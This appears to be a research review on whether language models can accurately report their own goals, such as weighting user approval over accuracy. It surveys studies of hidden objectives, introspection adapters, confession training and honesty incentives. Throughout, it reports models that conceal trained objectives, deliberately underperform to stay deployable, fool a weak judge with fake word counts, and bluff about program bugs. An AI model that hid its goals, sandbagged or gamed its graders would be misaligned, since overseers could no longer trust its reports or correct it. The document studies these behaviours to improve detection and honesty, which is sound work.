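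One of these two models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score. The confidence it attached to that answer was somewhat informative. It was lower after a real change and scored 0.647 on the same measure, which an evaluator who recorded only the answers would have missed.

Ferrara's result seems to conflict with Zou and colleagues' success with models of similar size, but the experiments differed in several ways. Ferrara did not choose concepts that the models were already good at locating. The models also had to reply in a rigid data format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a fixed answer format suppressed detection in Gemma 3 27B, though not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Some of the failure could therefore come from how Ferrara asked. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tried several ways of asking about an injected "pain"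 state that changed a model's behaviour. None produced more reports of the state than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

The argument about margins for error cannot explain failures like these, because the changes were large enough for the classifier to separate the two kinds of trial without error. The information just didn't affect the model's answer, as with an assistant that says "accuracy comes first" at every checkpoint. Training can fix this for a particular kind of change. After Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to report such changes, the model answered correctly on all 100 trials with a new injection and all 100 without one.

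*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) provides the clearest case of a failure confined to the boundary. Geiping trained models to report states that arise in normal use. Many networks contain groups of components called experts, and a router at each layer selects a few of them to process each piece of text. A typical question is which expert the router at layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". No outsider could learn this from the text, and in a layer with 256 experts a random guess would be right one time in 256. During training, Geiping took the correct answer from the same run of the network that processed the question, so the answer always described the model's state at that moment.

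The models learned to answer most kinds of question, both in free conversation and in fixed templates, but they could not learn to report what share of the total weight the leading expert had received. As the router's choices changed with further training, the reports mostly changed to match, so they were grounded in the router's current choices rather than memorised.

Sometimes two experts almost tie. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on whether the computer processes one conversation at a time or several together, can decide which comes first. In these cases the model still named one of the two leading experts, but it was effectively guessing which one ranked first. As the argument about margins for error predicts, the model's reports were good when one expert was clearly ahead and failed when a very small change would have reversed the order. Even then, "one of these two" would have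 been correct, much as "about equally" would be for an assistant whose w is close to 0.5.

This training was possible because a program can record every choice the router makes. Nobody has such a record of w, so developers who wanted to train an assistant to report its goal this way would first have to measure the goal by some other means, or give the assistant one they had chosen.

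## Can models report goals that training gave them?

Nobody can look up how much weight a commercial assistant gives to pleasing people, but researchers can train a preference they choose into a model and then ask the model about it. If the training examples show the preference without describing it, the model can't answer by repeating a description of itself from its training data.

### Tendencies that no example names

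Jan Betley and colleagues used this method in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), Betley's team fine-tuned models on example decisions until the models were broadly risk-seeking or risk-averse, and the models could then say with significant accuracy which they were. The conversations contained no clues about the trained tendency.

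Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights that leave the original network unchanged. Gemma 2 9B learned to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. All its answers to questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety fitted its training. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B learned to write insecure code, and between 82% and 85% of its answers about the security of its code were right, depending on how much of the network the adapter covered.

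Gemma 2 27B learned a game in which it had to get a user to say a secret word without saying it first. The researchers then asked about the word it was trying to get the user to say, for example by requesting a dictionary definition. It answered correctly 66–72% of the time when the word was "ring" and 56–68% when it was "spring". Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to pursuing a goal, because the model has to work towards an outcome over a whole conversation. The model's reports were also least accurate on this task.

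The researchers got nearly the same answers without an adapter by adding a single fixed pattern to the model's activations. When they used the pattern for risky choices to ask about code, or the other way round, only 10–22% of answers were right. But a pattern that makes the idea of risk more prominent could lead a model to choose gambles and also to say the word "risk", without the first causing the second. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to seek risk may also have trained it to describe itself as risk-seeking. Geiping attributes a general form of this worry to Morris and Plunkett, which is that a report can be true without being grounded in the internal state it describes, because a parallel structure happens to coincide with that state.

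### How far apart must two priorities be?

A question about risk or safety has only two answers, but Plunkett and colleagues asked models for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices, 50 by each of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one per attribute, and the character picked the option with the higher weighted total. The training examples never included the weights.

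The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for every character and used these to estimate its actual weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighted each attribute. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect. Answers from the original models, before this training, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. The models also couldn't have inferred their weights by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both a choice and a report.

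A second round of fine-tuning, on correct reports for half of the characters, raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

They do not say how often a model puts two attributes in the wrong order, but one can estimate this from the correlation. Suppose that, with both sets of weights in standard units,

stated weight = r × actual weight + √(1 − r²) × noise

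where r is the correlation and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the actual weights of two attributes differ by D points, then

chance of the wrong order = Φ(−rD / (57.7 × √(2(1 − r²))))

The 57.7 is the standard deviation of weights spread evenly from −100 to 100.

| Gap between actual weights | Wrong order, r = 0.54 | Wrong order, r = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 44% | 39% |
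| 50 points | 35% | 25% |
| 100 points | 22% | 9% |
| 200 points | 6% | under 1% |

If an evaluator will accept a 10% chance of error, the two weights have to be at least 163 points apart before the second round of training and 95 points apart after it. With random weights, about 97% of pairs are closer than 163 points and 72% are closer than 95, so the reports do not meet that standard for most pairs. Before the second round, the reports are about as accurate as reading each weight with an error whose standard deviation is 90 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0.45, nine times the 0.05 assumed earlier for the assistant's estimate of w, the weight it gives to pleasing the user over being accurate. After the second round, the standard deviation is 0.26 on the same scale.

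These figures are probably somewhat too pessimistic. A model that overstated all of Macbeth's weights equally would lower the correlation even if it ranked them correctly, and the researchers' estimates of the actual weights contain some error. But even if the true error were half as large, the zone would still be wide. Williamson's argument implies a zone that could be very thin, so most of the errors here must have another cause.

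It is also unclear whose preferences the models were reporting. A model might have learned something like a fact about Macbeth, such as that he dislikes high ceilings, and used it both to choose for him and to describe his tastes. An assistant that describes its priorities is supposed to be reporting its own rather than a character's.

### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of five sizes and looked inside the networks. All five learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, came to report its new weights accurately. The researchers cannot fully explain why the reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

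In the largest model, accurate reporting came much later than good choices. At step 1,000 of training, its actual weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its stated weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with its actual ones. By step 3,000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, however, accurate reports either developed along with the choices or never developed.

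Removing parts of the adapter layer by layer suggested that the later Qwen version stored information about preferences five or six layers earlier in the network than the earlier one did. The researchers hypothesize that a preference has to be stored early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. A further experiment supports this. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

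Atkinson and colleagues mainly tested whether choosing and reporting use the same parts of the network. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair for one new character, with one adapter built on the early version of the large model and the other on the late version. Both adapters in a pair chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and to the reports, then compared the two profiles. On a scale where 1 means identical profiles and 0 means unrelated ones, the average similarity was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

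They also switched on only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full adapter's effect. This is the best evidence so far that some reports of implanted preferences are grounded, because it comes from intervening in the network and not just from comparing answers.

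The similarity score can't yet show an evaluator whether a particular model reports its goals accurately, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might also be right for the wrong reasons. Every accurate reporter was built on the late version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so the extra training could have changed the similarity for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Among 100 characters built on the early version, similarity and accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.197).

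All these reports came from models that had to answer immediately. When the researchers let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps it worked through imaginary choices and inferred its weights from them, though this single run does not test that explanation.

### Objectives a model has learned to hide

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's responses during training, and to conceal this. In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues questioned a replica of that model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Across 100 general questions about its behaviour, the replica reported 2 of 52 such biases.

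The researchers then added an adapter that they had trained on hundreds of other models to make each one describe its implanted behaviour. With this adapter, the replica reported 16 of the biases, including one that its training had not directly taught. But it never reported the objective behind all of them, which was to get high scores from reward models. An evaluator could have learned about these biases from the model without learning its goal.

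The low figure of 2 doesn't show that the replica was ignorant, because its training had discouraged disclosure. The adapter's success suggests that the network held more information about its behaviour than it normally reported. But such adapters also make models report things they don't do. Two models had been trained to underperform deliberately, and 33.0% of their responses claimed something like this, but so did 15.8% of responses from models with other faults.

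In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) implanted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, across 56 models. Before the researchers trained them not to confess, the models often readily admitted their behaviours when asked. Some models had learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents that described fictional tests in which the model showed it. The second group confessed more, even after the training against confession. A model that has read about its own behaviour can repeat what it read, so training on demonstrations allows a fairer test of self-knowledge. In Li, Phuong and Tan's *Spilling the Beans* (2025), the model could also repeat what it had read, because the researchers wrote the hidden objectives into its instructions and then tested whether it would admit them.

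### Reports about assistants in general

A model could also describe itself correctly by working out what a model like it would probably do, either from general knowledge or from its own past outputs. The standard test for this, used in *Looking Inward*, compares a model's predictions of its own behaviour with another model's predictions of that behaviour. After Llama 70B and GPT-4o had both trained on records of Llama's behaviour, Llama predicted features of its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o, which is generally the stronger model. Training on more records raised GPT-4o's score to only 35.2%.

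The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer more like a Claude model, without telling it about the change. When they asked it to predict answers that had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. So the predictions partly followed the change, as grounded reports should.

This advantage disappeared on a question close to the one users ask about the assistant. The researchers had models predict whether Llama would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" or gave a misleading hint. Llama predicted correctly 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%, where guessing would score 50%. Llama's predictions were fairly accurate, but another model could have learned everything in them from Llama's past behavior.

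Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test on behaviour that nobody had deliberately implanted. They used nine evaluations, on topics such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, and twelve models, some of which were the same network with reasoning switched on or off. Each evaluation covered many situations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the situations were school and university subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict these rates.

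When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did, with an average correlation of 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B said it would never give up a correct answer in any subject. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when they saw the same questions and were asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, their answers predicted their own behaviour about equally well, at 0.28. Each model's behaviour correlated more strongly, at 0.35, with what other models predicted about themselves.

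Showing models their past behaviour raised the correlation to 0.19, but a different model given the same record reached 0.28. This suggests that models are not good at learning about themselves from their own outputs. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. Where a high rate would be harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be, on average, 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

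On some evaluations, such as the one that measures which subjects models find hard, models resemble each other too much for this test to reveal any self-knowledge. But on two evaluations of whether agents break the rules they work under, most of the variation was specific to each model. On both, the models' predictions about themselves had a correlation with their behaviour 0.20 higher than their predictions about agents in general did. However, the average of what the other models said about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least about as well as its own answers did. The frontier models in the study showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones.

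These results are compatible with the successes on implanted preferences. A model can't infer from general knowledge about assistants that it weights ceiling height at −80 when it chooses for Macbeth, so a correct answer must come from its training on those choices. For ordinary behaviour such as sycophancy, however, a model has been trained on a lot of text about what assistants are like, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that its usual training doesn't reward it for tracking its own tendencies. They also suggest that a rate across many situations, such as the assistant's w, may not be represented anywhere in the computation that produces a single answer.

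### Weak goals and goals that nobody planned

Most implanted preferences are strong and deliberate, but a goal that appears by accident may be weak. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) studied a model while it was still acquiring a behaviour. They trained Qwen3 14B to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a particular code word, and saved five versions during training. They scored each version from 0, if the code word made no difference, to 1, if the model always answered in French when the code word was present and never when it was absent.

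The researchers trained a separate adapter for each version to get reports from it. The adapter pushed the model's internal state towards the pattern that its training examples produced. They then asked the model 100 general questions, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers mentioned the switch to French. At most 8% of questions were successes at behaviour scores of 0.00 and 0.26, and more than half were at scores of about 0.70 and above.

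So a model that had partly acquired the behaviour hardly ever reported it, even with the adapter's help. But the experiment covers only one behaviour and has no versions between 0.26 and 0.70, so the real change could be gradual. The adapter also complicates the result, because a weaker behaviour presumably gives it a weaker pattern to amplify. Models may do worse without an adapter. Qwen3 14B gave no correct reports without one in three other cases, where it had learned to lie, to slip poison into recipes or to bring up German nationalism. These behaviours appear mainly under particular conditions, and other research has found that models are especially bad at reporting such behaviours.

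Harmful behaviour can also spread beyond what developers trained. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. The models began to produce insults and dangerous advice, though the training examples contained neither. The researchers then partly reversed this by training the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they scored the models' responses for harmfulness and had the models rate themselves on scales such as "good" to "evil". Models that gave more harmful responses tended to rate themselves worse, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across 15 models.

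| Stage | Harmfulness, trivia | Self-rating, trivia | Harmfulness, code | Self-rating, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After harmful training | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After corrective training | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the models averaged 0.07 for harmfulness and 0.04 for their self-ratings. In the trivia models, the corrective training left more than half of the increase in harmfulness but only about a sixth of the increase in self-rating, so they described themselves as nearly harmless when they could still do considerable harm. In the code models, more than half of both increases remained, so the self-ratings stayed in proportion to harmfulness.

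The gap in the trivia models may be smaller than it looks, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten responses to each prompt. A model that is only occasionally harmful therefore gets a high score, while its self-rating may describe its usual behavior. The high self-ratings before the correction may also be misleading, since a model that has learned to answer questions wrongly may call itself evil as another wrong answer. This is less of a problem for the code models, which had not learned to state falsehoods.

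The experiment therefore gives some hope that models can report goals nobody planned, as long as the change is large and affects most of what they say. A slight shift towards flattery, which adding users' ratings to the reward could cause, would be much harder to report. Models have a stock, favourable description of how they respond to pressure from users, and it barely varies with their behaviour. Even if an assistant could read its own w as well as the trained models of Plunkett and colleagues could read their weights, a rise in w from 0.45 to 0.55 would increase the chance that it says it puts approval first from 42% to only 58%.

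## What can honesty training achieve?

Developers who find that a model describes its goals badly can try to train it to be more honest, but first they have to decide what an honest model would say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how its models should behave, and the October 2026 version makes honesty and transparency one of its five values. One strict reading of honesty is to assert only what one knows, so that an assistant may say it puts approval first only if it knows that it does.

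### Knowing whether one complies

Srinivasan (*Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege*, 2015) argues that nobody can always tell whether they are following such a rule. A rule permits or requires an action when some condition holds. Someone who cannot always know whether the condition holds cannot always know whether the action would comply, even if she is competent and knows the rule. Williamson argues that there is no condition whose presence or absence we can always know. If he is right, every rule has this problem.

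Making the rule depend on knowledge does not help. Srinivasan (2013), in *The Fragile Estate*, points out that changing "if this is so" to "if you know that this is so" only replaces one condition with another that has its own boundary. The same is true of "if you believe it" and "if your evidence makes it probable". Suppose, as before, that the assistant needs a margin of 50 checkpoints. It then knows from checkpoint 550 that it puts approval first, but it does not know that it knows until checkpoint 600. Between those checkpoints, saying "I put approval first" would comply with the rule, but the assistant is not in a position to know this.

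An assistant that said nothing about its goals would always comply, since the rule only limits what it may assert. Its silence would not help someone who wants to learn those goals.

Srinivasan does not conclude that such rules are useless. Her example is the rule to set the Passover table for the number of guests plus one. A guest may not come, so the host cannot always know how many places to set, but people follow the rule without much trouble. Similarly, an assistant far from the boundary could know that it was complying.

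She also distinguishes breaking a rule from deserving blame. Fred knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities, researches them thoroughly, and gives to the less effective one because his evidence is misleading. He has broken the rule, but nobody should blame him. An assistant just past the boundary could have the same excuse for wrongly denying its goal. But reinforcement learning makes low-scoring answers less likely whether or not the model could have known better.

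### Weaker rules

"Say only what you believe" is a less demanding rule, because a model with a false belief about its goal can still follow it. The rule also seems close to how models understand assertion. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) described a speaker called Robin to 12 models and asked how likely she was to say various things. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that something is true, but she believes it is false. Every model treated a denial as something she might say, except one small model with its reasoning switched off. Across all the situations, the ratings from three of the four model families fitted the rule "say what you believe" better than "say what your evidence supports".

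These ratings show what models expect of a speaker, but the models may not follow the same rule. An assistant that did follow it could sincerely say "accuracy comes first" even when shown a long record of its own flattery.

A rule against misleading people gives different results near the 50% cut-off. If w, the weight the assistant gives to pleasing the user, is 0.49, then "accuracy comes first" is true, but a user who hears it may conclude that the assistant hardly ever flatters. "The two matter to me about equally" would again be the better answer.

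A rule that the assistant must state its uncertainty also lets it speak near the boundary. The assistant would have to know its own probability to follow the rule exactly, but a rough statement such as "I can't tell which comes first" leaves more room for error. An assistant with no usable estimate of w could truthfully say this at every checkpoint.

### Labels have margins too

Whichever rule developers choose, they can reward only what they can measure. Suppose they estimate w by testing the assistant's behaviour, then reward the assistant when its report of whether it puts approval first matches their estimate. If their estimate is as noisy as the assistant's own, they will mislabel an assistant at w = 0.52 34% of the time. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they will penalise the assistant for a true report about 23% of the time and reward it for a false one about 12%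 of the time.

Random errors like these would matter little if developers measured w again for every training example. Saying "yes" would earn an assistant at 0.52 the reward 66% of the time, and saying "no" 34%, so it would still learn the true answer. But developers are more likely to test a model once and use the result for every example about it, which leaves a 34% chance that all the examples teach this assistant to deny its goal. A biased test is worse, because one that underestimates w by 0.03 on average will teach most assistants between 0.50 and 0.53 to give the wrong answer.

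Labels are most reliable far from the boundary, where errors are very rare. A model with a decent estimate of w would need them least there, but they could still help a model whose reports are ungrounded.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, built labels of this kind from real measurements. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and gave them 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence and hacking. Another model scored each response from 1 to 5 for how far it went along with the request. For each category, the label came from

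shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

A positive shift means the model became riskier. The researchers trained adapters to make the fine-tuned models report these shifts, and the training carried over to new models and new categories. This work is closer to what developers need than experiments with implanted behaviours, because many of these models had changed in ways nobody intended.

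The labels are least reliable where the shift is small. Each category has about 117 requests on average. If the change in score varied between requests with a standard deviation of 1.5 (an illustrative figure), the measured shift would have a standard error of about 0.14. A model whose true shift was +0.1 would then appear to have become safer about 24% of the time, and the adapter would learn from the wrong label.

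### Owning up to small mistakes

Some developers train models to be honest about things that are easy to check and hope that the honesty spreads, so that they don't have to label goals. Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way on just 770 short conversations. In each, the model answered a school-level factual question, correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

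The researchers tested the model on four long tasks, instructing it in each to pursue a hidden objective and keep it secret. In one, it had to book flights for visitors while secretly using only American Airlines, although those flights cost far more. Afterwards they asked it directly whether it had a hidden objective. The trained model scored 0.98 and the original scored 0 on a measure that combines the share of hidden objectives exposed with the share of admissions that were correct, where 1 is perfect. False admissions were rare, at 0–1%. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details of the objectives from the trained model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

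These results are striking for so little training, but they show more about the model's willingness to disclose an objective than about its self-knowledge, since it could read the objective in its instructions. When Li and colleagues asked the trained model about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had carried out, it detected hidden objectives almost as well as in its own, though it gave fewer details. Detecting these objectives therefore does not require access to a goal inside the model itself. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not work for objectives that come from training.

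The training also reduced how often the model followed the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, from 72% to 61%. The test objectives came with an order to conceal them, so some of the increase in honesty could be disobedience, though the researchers doubt that this is the main cause.

Another of their experiments is directly relevant to label error. They used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong. It usually gave the same wrong answer, so it presumably believed that answer. In one version of the training, the model learned to call its answers true or false according to the facts, and in the other, according to what it believed. Training on the facts mostly failed to produce honesty about hidden objectives, but training on the model's beliefs largely succeeded.

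So training a model on an accurate label can still teach it to say something it doesn't believe. Suppose an assistant just past the boundary sincerely but wrongly believes that it puts accuracy first. If developers train it to say that it doesn't, its report becomes true, but the assistant is learning to contradict its own belief.

### Confessions

In 2025 Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to reward a model for honesty even when it has just cheated. After answering, the model writes a confession, in which it lists what a good answer should have done and states whether its own answer did it. The confession earns a separate reward based only on honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself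 in.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge was a weaker model that counted words badly. The model learned to fool it by writing "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge got worse at catching bad answers. The same weak judge also rewarded the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Barak and colleagues think this is because a judge can easily check a fault once someone has pointed it out.

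They illustrate the incentive with a judge that a dishonest confession fools half the time. Honesty then pays better as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study the same comparison in a task where a model judges computer programs. It can call a program correct, which no test can prove, and collect a payment b. Or it can call the program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which pays r if the input works. If a proportion p of these inputs work, then to a first approximation training favours the honest verdict on a buggy program when

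p × r / b > 1

A denial of wrongdoing is like the verdict "correct" because it is very hard to prove, while a confession with evidence is like the failing input. In seven sets of experiments, which included logic puzzles, school mathematics and programs, the honest response had not collapsed (fallen to 20% of cases or fewer) at the end of any run with a ratio above 1. When the ratio was below 1, it usually did collapse, unless training raised p quickly enough. In one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still extract the truth from the internal states of models that had learned to bluff.

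Larger rewards for honesty are not always better. At a reward ratio of 2, two programming models recognised correct programs about as often as they had before training. At a ratio of 3, one recognised only 45% of correct programs and the other 52%, and they reported bugs in the rest. Rewarding confessions too heavily could similarly produce models that confess to things they have not done.

Confessing a motive is harder than confessing an act because there is no failing input to show. In one test Barak and colleagues used, the model reads that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50%, and it may deliberately answer questions wrongly. The model did worse on this test after confession training. In most of the cases the researchers inspected, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say it did so to stay under the limit. They call these cases borderline, but the missing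 explanation is what someone trying to learn the model's goal needs.

Confessions also fail more often when a model breaks a rule out of confusion than when it does so on purpose. A model that cannot tell which side of a boundary it is on is confused in this way, so it would not know if it had a violation to confess.

### A second voice

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) train an adapter to review a model's answers and report on them honestly. The adapter is off while the model answers and is turned on only afterwards, so developers can train it to flag problems as readily as they like without changing how the model behaves towards users.

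They tested it on a copy of the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model never admitted exploiting them. With it, the best version flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a bias and passed 95.3% of those that did not. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the same responses flagged only 46.1% of those that exploited a bias. The adapter's training included no examples of these biases, and its reviews sometimes named the bias, such as a preference for mentioning countries' populations.

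The comparison does not quite test introspection, because the model had learned about the invented biases partly from documents that ordinary Llama had never read. The reviewer may have recognised a familiar bias in the text, as any well-informed reader could.

Dietz and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may be wrong because they do not know what a model was thinking. If they train it to admit to mistakes it did not make, it will learn misleading patterns instead of honesty. They therefore give the model instructions designed to bring out a fault, and keep only examples where they can reliably tell that it misbehaved and was aware of it. This filter is sensible, but it removes the borderline cases, so the reviewer gets little practice with them.

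Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on hundreds of models to detect lasting behaviours rather than faults in a single answer. On AuditBench, an AI investigator with ten guesses per model identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time when it used the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool.

The adapter works less well on behaviours that a model has had all along. When Shenoy and colleagues added two behaviours after training the adapter, models described them in 22% and 26% of their answers, compared with 8% and 10% when the original model already had the behaviour throughout the adapter's training. The lower rates are still encouraging because they are above zero, even though the adapter had never had to report that behaviour. But it would be harder to get an assistant to report a tendency to flatter users if it had that tendency from the start than if a later update introduced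 it.

### When conduct and self-assessment disagree

Agolli argues that using a model's honest self-assessment to correct its conduct can make the model worse, and so can rewarding the model whenever its self-assessment and conduct agree. The invented set of a thousand cases shows how this can happen.

Suppose a system has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reliable critic has warned against all of them. The critic is right in 900 cases, where the reasoning was bad, but in the other 100 the reasoning was sound. The system has an internal signal that is usually present when its reasoning was sound, and it keeps only the conclusions that come with this signal. Its self-assessment cannot use the signal, so it relies on a different cue, such as the result of an imperfect check, and approves a conclusion only when that cue is present.

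| Internal signal | Self-assessment's cue | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 |

Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point, keeping an unsound one loses a point, and dropping one scores zero. The system keeps the 140 conclusions in the top two rows, of which 95 are sound and 45 unsound, so it scores 50. The self-assessment approves 40 sound conclusions and rejects 880 unsound ones, so it is right in 920 of 1,000 cases.

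If the self-assessment has a veto, it removes the 101 conclusions in the second row, 57 of which are sound. That leaves 38 sound conclusions and one unsound one, and the system's score falls to 37. An excellent overall record is weak evidence of how accurate the self-assessment is when a veto would make a difference, because in those cases another source of information disagrees with it.

Rewarding agreement between a system's self-assessment and its decisions is no safer, because the system could earn the reward either by obeying the self-assessment or by learning to approve whatever it has already decided to keep. Agolli describes two sets of cases in which the self-assessment rejects everything and the system keeps 140 conclusions. Letting the self-assessment veto those conclusions lowers the score from 50 to 0 in the first set, where 95 are sound, but raises it from −50 to 0 in the second,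 where only 45 are. The amount of disagreement is the same in both sets, so it can't be used to tell whether the self-assessment or the decisions need correcting.

Suppose an assistant puts accuracy first in its replies but describes itself as a flatterer. Rewarding it when its self-description matches its replies might correct the description, or it might teach the assistant to flatter. Developers need independent evidence about the replies before they can tell whether to change the description or the replies.

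Agolli proposes treating a negative self-assessment as a reason to check a conclusion, which can help even when the self-assessment is a poor basis for overruling the system. Among the conclusions that the system keeps, 44 of the 101 that the self-assessment rejects are unsound, compared with one of the 39 that it approves. Suppose the system then reports the conclusions it keeps, under the same scoring, and can check any of them first for a deduction of 0.2 points each. Checking only those that the self-assessment rejects raises the combined score for keeping and reporting from 100 to 123.8.

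### Abstaining, moving and matching

Developers can also try to prevent false reports near a boundary, most obviously by teaching a model to say "I don't know". In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small model did school mathematics and could earn a reward for declining to answer. It got about 70% of the problems right when it answered, so if a correct answer earns a reward of 1, declining should become the better choice at a reward of about 0.7. When the reward for declining was too high, the model ended up answering at most a fifth of the problems, so it must have been declining many that it could have solved.

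Bottman and Oblomkov did not ask their models about goals, but the same thing could easily happen if they had. If training rewards modesty, an assistant may learn to say, whatever its w, that no AI can really know its goals. Even an assistant that abstained only near the boundary would leave an evaluator uninformed about the models that are hardest to judge.

Moving the goal away from the boundary works better, at least in theory. If developers lower w from 0.48 to 0.30, an assistant that often said wrongly that it puts approval first will almost never do so, though it knows its own goal no better than before. Even an assistant that recites "accuracy comes first" without consulting its goal will be right for as long as w stays low.

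Later training could push w back up, much as fine-tuning on harmless data weakened models' refusals in earlier work that Yoshida and colleagues cite. A value of w that is far from one boundary can also be close to another. An assistant at 0.30 is far from the boundary when a user asks which priority comes first, but right at the boundary when a stricter user asks whether pleasing people gets less than 30% of the weight. Developers also need a fairly good measurement of w to know that they have moved it far enough.

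The remaining option is to train models to act as they say. This suits statements about what a model will do, because the model can make them true by acting on them. The training Li and colleagues used did not have this effect, since their model admitted its hidden objectives but carried them out about as often as before. Developers would have to reward follow-through separately, for example by asking the assistant how it will treat an essay and then checking whether its feedback matches.

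Rewarding the assistant for keeping its word has the same weakness that Agolli finds in rewards for agreement. The assistant could earn the reward by promising little ("I'll try to balance honesty and kindness"), or by saying it will flatter and then flattering. Developers can prevent this by setting the promise themselves, for example that the assistant will point out the essay's most serious fault, and rewarding the assistant only if it does. They are then training its conduct directly, and they must be able to recognise a serious fault that the assistant leaves out.

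## What can an evaluator learn from a model's report?

An evaluator who hears a true report may still wonder whether the assistant knew its goal or happened to be right. Whether it knew is harder to establish than the goal itself, because every further claim about knowledge has its own margin for error.

### One margin on top of another

The assistant puts approval first whenever w, the weight it gives to pleasing the user, is at least 0.5. Suppose it knows a claim about w if and only if the claim is true at every value within 0.1 of the actual value. Once w reaches 0.6, the assistant knows that it puts approval first.

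"The assistant knows that it puts approval first" is also a claim about w, and it is true only when w is at least 0.6. Knowing this second claim takes another 0.1, so w must be at least 0.7 for the assistant to know that it knows. A third layer of knowledge begins at 0.8, a fourth at 0.9 and a fifth at 1, the top of the scale.

The evaluator's own knowledge works the same way. If her measurements of w also have a margin of 0.1, she can know that the assistant puts approval first from 0.6, but she can know that *the assistant knows this* only from 0.7. In general,

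lowest w = 0.5 + assistant's margin + evaluator's margin

If she had a better instrument, with a margin of 0.02, she would need only 0.62. A regulator would have to add a third margin to know that she had established this.

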